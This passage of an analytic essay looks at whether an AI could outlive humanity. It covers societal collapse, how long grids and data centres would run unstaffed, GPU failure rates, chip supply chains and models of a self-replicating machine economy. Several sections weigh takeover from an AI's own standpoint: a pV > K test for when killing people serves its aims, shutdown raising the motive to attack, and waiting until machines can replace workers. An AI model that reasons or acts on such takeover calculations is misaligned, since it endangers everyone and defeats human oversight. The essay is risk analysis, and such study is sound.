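or about 1 in 3,000. Put the same people in 80 groups of 10,000, with the same 99% chance for each, and it rises to 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% much too pessimistic for groups that large and would put it at 90% at most, which gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000.

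These calculations suit droughts and local epidemics, which strike some groups and miss others, but not an AI that is looking for survivors, which would threaten every group at once, however many there were. Rodriguez was not considering that case, so her estimates apply to an attack that ends. They support RAND's view that an AI would usually have to keep working after society had collapsed.

### How societies fail

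The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a society will collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. According to A Happier World's video summary of a chapter on collapse in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the plague did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy, and the population recovered within two centuries. But around 1200 BC, several states of the eastern Mediterranean fell within about 50 years. Drought and raids from the sea played a part, but these states also relied on one another for food and tin. When trade broke down, most could not cope alone.

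Experts disagree about how large a shock the modern world could absorb. Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. One expert told her that some researchers expect the economy to fail if 40% of people die or stop working, though she could find no written source for the figure. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization, and some others think that losing half the population or less would probably cause collapse. But Rodriguez and most of the experts she consulted thought that if four billion people survived and infrastructure was undamaged, at least some regions would keep their critical systems running.

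The pessimists' main argument is that modern systems save money by sharing reserves, which helps with ordinary shortages but leaves less in reserve for a shortage that occurs everywhere. In one experiment, participants ran imaginary companies that supplied electricity to ten cities, and some of the companies could move surplus power from one city to another. In computer simulations of demand over long periods, those companies were 35 times as likely as the others to fail in all ten cities at once.

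Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, analysed more than 400 collapses over 5,000 years to look for common causes, according to ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely*. *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) describes the sequence he found. Rulers extract wealth from the population, which increases inequality. Inequality encourages corruption and conflict among elites, which weaken the state until a drought, war or other shock brings it down. Governments tended to fall within years or decades and economies within a century, while populations changed over several centuries.

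On this account, an attacker might need only a modest shock to bring down an already weak society. But Kemp's evidence comes mostly from regional societies, and Jehn notes that no state has suffered a lasting collapse since the colonial era. Countries whose governments fail usually keep some access to world markets and form a new government within a few years, partly because other states step in. Someone trying to cause a lasting collapse today would have to disable the countries that could help as well as the original target.

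### How far past recoveries carry over

Hiroshima recovered quickly from the atomic bomb of August 1945, which killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and water pumps were working, and the population returned to its earlier level within a decade. But the city could get engineers, food and materials from places the bomb had not touched. After a worldwide collapse there would be too few such places, or none.

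The Black Death is a better guide to mass death over a wide area, but it left tools, buildings and fields intact, and most of the survivors already knew how to farm. Rome shows how slow recovery can be when a whole system of trade and government disappears. The city had more than a million inhabitants at its height, and its population did not pass that level until the 1930s. None of these events killed more than 20% of the world's population, so the record contains no example of the disasters Rodriguez considered.

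Past collapses may also have been easier to live through. Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a collapse now would probably be longer and worse than any before it. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, a Guardian interview, he says that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome, and that most people in the past depended little on the state and could return to farming or to hunting and gathering. Most people today could not, and any fighting that accompanied a collapse could involve nuclear weapons. The Roman evidence is open to dispute, since a reader commenting on Jehn's essay cites research that attributes the Romans' shorter height to diseases spread through dense cities and long-distance trade, and points out that other measures of living standards fell after the empire did. Kemp's point about farming does not depend on the Roman evidence.

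A population can recover more easily than its industry. In a review of the research, Jehn (2024) describes a study of radiocarbon dates covering 30,000 years, in which most early populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years. Societies that had declined more often tended to recover faster, so a civilization that has had few declines may recover more slowly. Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering back to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years under good conditions: 2,000 to establish farming, 2,500 to build complex states and 500 to industrialize.

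Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one. These figures come from a draft written by 2020 and published in 2022 with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. In both cases Rodriguez expects recovery to be faster than humanity's first industrialization, because survivors would inherit books, engines, metal and some knowledge of how things once worked. How much this inheritance helped would depend on how soon they began rebuilding. If recovery took longer than a human lifetime, everyone who had run a power station or a steelworks would be dead, and their tacit knowledge would be lost.

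China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialized. Survivors of a global collapse would have only the technology left in the ruins. They would also find less coal and metal near the surface than the first industrial societies did, although Rodriguez thinks the machines and materials left behind would make up for some of the difference.

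The hardest thing to judge is whether a second industrial revolution would happen at all. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would invent it again in a suitable climate. Industrialization started only once, in Britain, and then spread. Some historians believe that ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, while others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Historians cannot settle the question because they have only one case to study.

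Rodriguez's draft puts the chance of recovering technological civilization between 97% and 99.99%, but this range accounts only for the risk that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they recovered. Rodriguez takes that risk to be 1 in 870,000 per year and compares it with the expected recovery time. The calculation assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialize. By 2022 Rodriguez had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years.

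Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, thinks it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or that survivors would fail to recover, but does not rule out either. In a comment on the video by A Happier World, Belfield argues that a more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, since they could be worse than today's. There is good historical reason to expect that people would survive a collapse, since many kinds of society have survived without industry. The evidence that they would recover is weaker, because nobody has ever had to rebuild an industrial society without help from another.

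### The order of difficulty

A catastrophe is easier to cause than a lasting collapse or extinction, because it requires only severe damage to one region, and the damage does not have to last. A lasting collapse would require an attacker to disable so many regions that none could rescue the others, and to keep them disabled until stocks ran out and skilled workers had dispersed. Extinction would require killing even people who never depended on civilization's systems and people in hiding. There have been many catastrophes and hundreds of regional collapses, but no global collapse or human extinction. This record fits that order of difficulty but cannot prove it, because an extinction would have left nobody to record it.

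The collapse of civilization could make it harder for an AI that still depended on people to cause human extinction. A worldwide collapse would cut off the electricity, spare parts and technicians that kept its data centres running, while a remote farming village might lose little that it needed to survive. The AI could therefore stop working before the last survivors died, unless its first attack killed everyone or made the planet uninhabitable.

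## What AI needs from people to keep running

How long an AI could keep running without people depends on which of its supplies fails first. If everyone stopped work at once and left every machine switched on, electricity would probably fail within about a day, and backup generators would keep data centres going for another day or two. If the power stayed on, the next limit would be broken parts, over months and years, and then the lack of new chips.

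### Power and cooling

At every moment, a grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage. Operators prevent this by adjusting the plants' output or cutting off customers. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes a close call in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and disabled power plants. The frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers.

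Nobody has tried running a national grid without operators, so estimates of how long it would last rest on engineers' judgement. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una answered a reader's question about a zombie attack with estimates for the United States and Canada. Una drew on months spent in power-plant control rooms and asked other specialists.

| Type of plant | Likely running time with nobody there | What would stop it |
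|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours at many plants | Unanswered alarms, or nobody to move the coal |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An event that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid would fail sooner than most of its plants, because each plant that shuts down leaves the others with more load to carry. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4–6 hours and a loss of power across most of both countries within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 plants went down within hours even though operators were working to contain it. The operators isolated a part of western New York that still had power and later used it to restart the rest.

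These figures are old guesses. When Una wrote, coal supplied about half of US electricity, and its share has since fallen. Una also assumed that nothing would respond to the alarms, which come every one to three hours at a typical coal plant. An AI with access to the controls might respond to many of them, but it would also need machinery to move coal. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, shows that coal plants held 111 to 114 days of fuel in September 2026. But at most plants a bulldozer has to push that coal onto a conveyor, and the bunkers inside hold about a day's supply at best.

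Research on this problem is thin. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), which deals with the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that studies of grid resilience mostly consider storms and cyberattacks that damage equipment, and calls the literature on the human side "very poor".

When the grid fails, a data centre runs on batteries for 5–10 minutes while its generators start. Most operators use diesel generators, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the industry standard requires 12 hours of fuel and that one of the largest cloud operators keeps up to 48. In Spain's 2025 blackout, a data centre with only 12 hours of fuel and no deliveries would have shut down four hours before the grid came back. Data centres there stayed on, but traffic at four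 major Iberian exchanges, where networks connect to one another, still fell by 33–70%.

If the grid lasted a day and backup fuel another 12 to 48 hours, most AI would stop within about three days. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might run for weeks. An AI that let the grid collapse would have little time to revive it. Only about a quarter of US power plants can go from a cold start to full output within an hour, and some coal and nuclear plants need more than half a day, according to EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour*.

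A cooling failure leaves even less time. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* explains that in a power cut the cooling plant stops at once, while computers on battery power keep producing heat. For *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers. At full load, the most powerful chips slowed themselves down to limit the heat after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C, and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C. The experiment dates from 2017 and used ordinary processors, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips, which run much hotter.

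The rack had two pumps, and with one switched off, coolant still flowed at 68% of its normal rate. An unstaffed data centre could keep running after one pump failed, but no one would be there to repair it before the other failed too.

### How fast the hardware fails

If nobody could make new chips, the old ones would eventually fail even if power and cooling kept working. The best evidence on how fast they would fail comes from training runs, in which thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, work together on one model for weeks.

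In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, the yearly loss would have been

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Newer figures are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. GPU computing and memory faults caused about 30% of them. That works out at about 3% of GPUs a year, if each server held eight.

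If working chips fail at a yearly rate f and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−ft)

where N₀ is the number at the start. With 100,000 GPUs and the Llama 3 rate of 0.09, after five years there would be

N(5) = 100,000 × e^(−0.45) ≈ 64,000

The table compares this with the newer Meta rate and with the rates at IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2–5% of IBM's hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

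| Failure rate | GPUs left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year (newer Meta run) | 97,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 | 23 years |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91,000 | 64,000 | 41,000 | 7.7 years |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 79,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 55,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 1.2 years |

The range is wide partly because companies count different things as failures, and many failures don't destroy anything. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Ten of those produced error codes whose standard remedy is a restart or reset.

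The lower rates look optimistic for other reasons. Meta's newer run did better partly because engineers had fixed known faults and removed unreliable GPUs. Staff traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven servers, in investigations that took hours to days. New designs can also be less reliable than old ones. Nvidia's H100 ran less than a third as long between memory errors as the earlier A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

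The formula also leaves out ageing. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, puts a GPU's lifetime at about 5–7 years. That estimate may reflect when owners upgrade to faster chips rather than when GPUs wear out, since the Meta rates imply longer lives. If GPUs do wear out at that age, the number still working would fall steeply after the fifth year, even if few had failed before then.

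An AI would probably lose the ability to train successors long before it lost the ability to run. In an ordinary training run, one broken GPU can stop all the others. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Their redesigned system raises that to 80% by letting unaffected groups of GPUs keep working. A trained model can run on a few servers, so failures elsewhere in the building need not affect it.

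### Making new chips

A chip begins as a crystal of extremely pure silicon. Factories slice the crystal into wafers, use light to print patterns on them, and build up the circuits in layers. The University of Illinois' *AI Hardware* explains that the process can fail at almost any step, and that a single atom of another element in the crystal can ruin a chip. Specialized companies in different countries make the equipment for the different steps.

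Several stages of chipmaking depend on one or a few companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) singles out ASML, whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns, and TSMC, which is central to making and packaging advanced chips. A few Korean and American firms make the high-speed memory. Each of these companies has its own suppliers, and ASML alone needs more than 5,000, according to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*.

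Extra capacity at one stage of the supply chain cannot make up for a missing stage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little if both designers use the same factory or the same memory supplier. Manufacturers also have to test a new supplier's products before relying on them, and switching chips can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that building a new chip factory can take several years and cost tens of billions of dollars. Those figures are for construction in a working world economy.

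The machines are also of limited use without people who know how to run them. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how serious an obstacle this tacit knowledge is. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

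Cotra replies that chip factories already struggle to meet demand, so companies have a financial reason to train AI on what these workers do. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI might learn the rest from textbooks, experiments and its own mistakes. Lee doubts that automation would be that profitable, because factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and keep staff for when something breaks. Lee admits to not knowing the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

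An AI has a far better chance of acquiring this knowledge while the workers are alive. It could watch them, ask questions and have them correct its errors. An AI that killed them first would face the task Lee describes and have to finish it before its existing chips wore out.

### How many people AI depends on

Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees, but neither offers a calculation. Cotra says the true number is unknown and wants someone to map the whole AI production stack, from mines to data centres, recording what people and machines do at each stage. Lee had given the same figure earlier in the conversation, but for a future society in which an AI directs human workers through earpieces. Soon afterwards, Lee was unsure whether the number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

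Any estimate of how many people AI needs depends on which workers are counted. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, observed that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A technician in a chip factory needs food, medical care and a way to get to work. Counting everyone who provides those things could include much of the world's workforce, while the number of people whose absence would stop a data centre within a month might be far smaller.

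A count of the people an AI needs also leaves out where they must be and what they must be able to do. Lee points out that if a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. A hundred million survivors with the wrong skills, or in the wrong places, might not be able to keep one chip factory open. Cotra still wants to track the number, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough willing or coerced helpers.

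### Would an AI destroy what keeps it running?

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger argues that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI with long-term aims has to keep running to pursue them, so it would defeat its own purposes by killing the people who operate the grid and make its chips. Cotra reaches the same conclusion in Planned Obsolescence.

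A capable AI might learn to do those jobs itself. Heninger accepts this but argues that the AI could not be confident of success without trying, because robots with good hands would still have to learn each skill. People could notice an AI trying to make chips or maintain its own grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was deceiving them about its aims. The AI could instead persuade or force the existing workers to help until it had learned enough, but Heninger thinks this would be hard because those workers live all over the world.

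The argument can be written as a comparison. Let p be the AI's own estimate of the chance that it could keep running without people. Let V be the value, by its own aims, of running without them, and K the value of leaving them alive. If being shut down is worth nothing to the AI, killing everyone serves its aims only if

pV > K

With V at 100 and K at 60, the AI would need to be more than 60% sure of surviving alone before an attack was worthwhile. But K depends on what the AI expects people to do. If it expected its developers to replace it next week, K might be only 5, and an attack would be worthwhile at any chance of survival above 5%. Heninger's argument is therefore weakest when an AI expects people to shut it down, which is also when the AI has the strongest motive to act against them.

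A commenter on the essay complains that Heninger lists obstacles without trying to solve them as the AI would, and so misses partial solutions. The failure rates above partly support this criticism. An AI would need power and maintenance from the first day, but it might have years before it needed a chip factory, and longer if it salvaged parts from dead servers.

The claim that testing would be conspicuous may also not hold. If companies automate chip factories and power plants for profit, as Cotra expects, AI systems will practise running them as part of ordinary business. People would see the work, but it wouldn't look like preparation for operating without humans.

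Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) asks how machines could build a supply chain to meet their own needs. The difficulty of doing so is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could survive alone, but the title's conclusion follows only if AI's dependence on people is permanent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens as that dependence declines. The AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero, and mutual benefit protects people only while the AI's dependence on them and the losses from fighting them together exceed the share of resources that people need. People might still be safe after that if the AI cared about them, wanted little that they had, or remained subject to laws that protected them.

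### Agents with no reason to hold back

Even while AI depends on people almost completely, that dependence does not stop people from misusing it. A terrorist group that attacks a power grid may not need its model to keep running afterwards. The model would have to recognize the attack and refuse to help, and its dependence on the grid does not ensure either.

AI could destroy the support it depends on by accident, without anyone weighing the consequences or choosing that outcome. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng speculates about a slow accident in which AI puts so many office workers out of a job that consumer demand collapses, and the chip industry collapses with it.

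An AI with short-term aims may also have little use for the people who maintain it. If its task ends tonight, 12 hours of diesel may be enough, and it would not matter to the result if every chip factory closed next year. Heninger replies that such an AI would have less reason to gather power or kill everyone. That is plausible for deliberate extinction, but an AI could still cause great harm as a side effect of finishing its task.

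Some long-term aims do not require the AI to survive. Heninger concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. An AI could also pursue a result that would last after it stopped running, such as the overheated planet in RAND's gas scenario.

An AI that does want to survive could still overestimate p. Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale. When Lablup and its partners trained a model on 60 servers, they hit a storage bottleneck that hadn't appeared in tests on two to four servers. An AI that had run one power plant and one small chip line could make the same mistake about an entire economy. Nobody has mapped the AI production stack, so the AI would have no complete list of dependencies to check. It might discover one it had overlooked only when a part ran out, after everyone who knew how to make that part had died.

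Heninger's argument is also about killing all humans, but much smaller attacks could still be disastrous. An AI that needed only tens of millions of people, about 1% of humanity or less, would have reason to protect them and the farmers and suppliers who support them, but perhaps not anyone else. A long blackout in a country with no chip factories and few data centres might do it almost no harm.

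## What a machine economy would need to sustain itself, and how fast it could grow

An AI could outlast its human workforce only if machines could already do that workforce's jobs. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

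The definition covers equipment as well as skill. An AI that knew how to run every power plant in a country would not meet it if there were few robots and people still did the physical work. Cotra sees this as an advantage. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain within a couple of years of AI becoming able to run it, and thinks anyone who doubts this disagrees about the future, not just about words.

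Keeping such a population going would involve five kinds of work.

| Task | What the machines must do | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | Keep power, cooling and buildings in working order | Servers stop within days |
| Repair | Find and fix faults, including ones nobody foresaw | Capacity shrinks with each fault |
| Replace | Make new chips, transformers and robots as old ones wear out | The population declines over years |
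| Expand | Mine more quartz and build more factories, power plants and data centres | The population stays the same size |
| Adapt | Find substitutes for exhausted materials and cope with heat, pollution and geomagnetic storms | A change in conditions eventually ends it |

The first three tasks would keep the population at its current size. AI systems could begin expanding without building anything, by making their own code more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same chips, but those gains would run out. Adaptation is the most demanding task, and Cotra expects it to require science far beyond what people know. It matters because Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency includes the word "indefinitely", so machines that could maintain, repair and replace themselves for 50 years and then failed would not meet it.

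### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how far automation has gone by asking what would happen to a sector's output if people stopped working in it. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle without farmers.

A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something in it unaided, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the machines would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner slows a chess computer down without improving its play.

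A sector can be highly automated and still be inadequate for a machine economy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plan from the 1970s for a factory in which a crew of 10 would do the work of about 750 people. That would remove almost 99% of the jobs, but the factory would still produce nothing without people if its machines stopped whenever the crew left.

Cotra applies the three stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole production stack. Self-sufficiency corresponds to adequacy in AI production, because the machines only have to manage without people, not make chips as well as people do. Supremacy would come much later. Adequacy in AI research would not be enough, since an AI could design its own successors and still depend on people to run the power plants.

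### Making every part

Von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself without containing an endless series of descriptions. A complete description of the machine would seem to need a description of itself, since it is part of the machine, then a description of that description, and so on forever. He avoided this by using the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy, so it never has to describe itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains his imaginary machine, which is surrounded by spare parts and reads its instructions from a tape. It picks up one part at a time, puts back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the others into a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

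Assuming a sea of parts leaves out the hardest practical problem, which is where the parts come from. An economy has closure if it makes every input it needs. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that these inputs include the tools for making the parts.

A NASA summer study in 1980 tried to design a factory on the Moon that would have closure, meaning that it could supply everything it needed to copy itself. Freitas and Zachary, who report the study's results, describe a 100-ton "seed" that would mine lunar soil and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. They distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from engineers on Earth would lack closure of information. A factory with full closure would also have to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

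Designers would have to work towards closure in steps. They would list the parts the factory could not make and add machines to make them, but those machines would have parts of their own. Suppose the first design has n kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average r further kinds. If r is less than 1, the total is

n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)

A starting list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if r is 0.5 and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. A complete list is possible, because the machines in today's world economy already make all the world's machines, though with human help. The study could not determine how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

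The last few percent of a factory's materials would take the most work to obtain. NASA's team calculated that a factory would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery if it were made of 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms if it used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less would supply over 90% of what the factory needed, and it would process the rest to get scarce elements. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, so a factory here would have to process less, but rare materials would probably still take a disproportionate share of the work.

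The team suggested importing the last 5–10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings. These imports would have to grow with the number of factories. If each 100-ton copy needed 4 tons of imports, 1,000 factories that each copied themselves once a year would need 4,000 tons a year. Percentages by weight also overstate how close a factory is to copying itself, because one that makes 96% of its own mass but no computer chips can't make a working copy.

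### A growth model

Economists can work out how fast a closed economy could grow by following where its output goes. If nobody consumes anything, all output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is yearly output and g is the growth rate. For each unit of yearly output, A is the amount used up as current inputs, such as fuel and steel, D is the amount that replaces worn-out capital, and B is the stock of capital needed. The term containing g is the new capital that lets the economy produce more.

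Take an economy with a single sector, where A is 0.4, D is 0.1 and B is 0.7. Dividing by x gives

1 = 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.7g

so g is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, which is 0.97 years. Half of what this economy makes goes on running and repairing it, and the other half is enough to build a second economy of the same size in about a year.

The model also shows how well machines would have to manage alone. Suppose that when people leave, the same capital produces only a fraction u of its former output but wears out as fast as before. Both D and B, measured per unit of output, then rise by a factor of 1/u, and the growth rate becomes

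g = (0.6u − 0.1) / 0.7

| Output lost when people leave | Growth rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Doubles in about a year |
| 50% | 0.29 | Doubles in 2.4 years |
| 75% | 0.07 | Doubles in about 10 years |
| 83% | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 90% | −0.06 | Halves in about 12 years |

Machines that kept a tenth of the old output going would have reached adequacy, because they could produce something unaided. But they would wear things out faster than they replaced them, so the economy would slowly shrink to nothing. Self-sufficiency therefore requires slightly more than adequacy, with output at least high enough to replace what wears out.

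All of this assumes closure. If the economy can't make some essential lubricant and has a stock that would last two years at the current rate of use, growth at 0.71 a year will exhaust it in about 15 months. Production will then stop, however small a share of costs the lubricant was. Output would fall more slowly if the economy couldn't replace one essential kind of machine. In the example, about 14% of capital wears out each year (0.1 / 0.7), so the economy would lose half of those machines, and about half its output, in roughly five years. A fixed yearly supply from outside would prevent the decline but limit the economy to the size that the supply could support.

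### Binder's 402 industries

A real economy has many industries that buy from one another, so in the full model x is a list of each industry's output, and A, D and B are tables. An entry in A might be the value of the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. An entry in B might be the value of the machine tools a car factory needs for each dollar of yearly output. Von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which all the industries could grow together, and the relative sizes they would need to do so.

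Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied this method to 2017 US government data on 402 industries. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, including controlling robots, but that other technology stays the same. In this scenario, robots and data centres replace workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the essay, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock.

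Binder finds that output would double about once a year. The series adds complications one at a time, and its growth rates correspond to these doubling times in years:

| Complication added | Factories keep their current hours | Factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
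| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials sit in half-finished buildings while everything else expands. In the one-sector model, a delay of τ years changes the equation to

1 = A + D + gBe^(gτ)

With a one-year delay, the growth rate g falls from 0.71 to about 0.45, and the doubling time rises from one year to about 1.5. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets a similar result from the full data. Even with an average delay of two years before building materials become useful, and six months for equipment, output doubles in 1.5 years when factories run around the clock. An average delay of two years corresponds to about four years of construction, because builders add the materials gradually. By comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

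In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%, while robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Binder concludes that growth would not change significantly even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, but this understates the effect. In the series' own figures for factories staffed around the clock, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Doubling in 1.5 years would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

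### Growth before and after full automation

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes a first stage, before full automation, in which AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising each of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and their firms about three times as well run. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to about 10.

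The factor of three for better-run firms is probably too high. It comes from the gap between the best firms and the average one, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* attributes only about a third of the productivity differences within industries to things AI could change, such as management and research. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors.

In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, US manufacturers use capital worth about twice their annual output, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, or faster if they ran day and night under better management. Second, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and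 rapid growth would require many new factories. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labour, they get about a year from both methods, although elsewhere in the note they say the doubling time is likely to be a few years.

They also expect growth to speed up, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Robots would multiply 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a constant rate.

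In the third stage, machines too small to see build larger objects, and the machine population might double in days or weeks. The main evidence is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These comparisons have the same weakness as von Neumann's sea of parts, since flies and rats eat complex materials that other organisms have already made. Davidson and Hadshar present the whole note as rough work and warn that if one type of equipment were slow to get cheaper, it could hold back everything else.

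### Starting alone or with help

How long a machine economy takes to grow also depends on how it starts. Suppose there are 20,000 capable robots, and their number doubles every year without outside help. Reaching 20 million, a thousandfold increase, would take about ten years, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches 20 million robots around the fourth year, starting from almost none, because the human economy does much of the early work. Existing factories make the first robots and machine tools, and existing power plants supply the electricity. If outside factories add m robots a year to a population that also grows by itself at rate g, the number after t years is

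N(t) = N₀e^(gt) + (m/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If a population of 20,000 robots doubles every year and also gains a million robots a year from outside, it reaches 20 million in 3.9 years. Supplying a million a year would require a large new industry, but the series cites an estimate that the world could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

Machinery production could double within months because it starts from such a small share of output, but other parts of the economy would take longer to grow. Electricity production, which is already a large industry and needs expensive plants, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that robot output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open, and opening one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than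 two years in most Western countries.

If people disappeared early, even the ten-year path would probably be out of reach. 20,000 robots spread across 402 industries would be about 50 per industry, hardly enough to run American mining or steelmaking, so the machine economy would not have closure and could not double. More than half of the AI's chips would also break over the same ten years, at the failure rate Meta recorded when training Llama 3. An AI with long-term aims would therefore do better to let people build the machine economy first.

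### Doubts about yearly doubling

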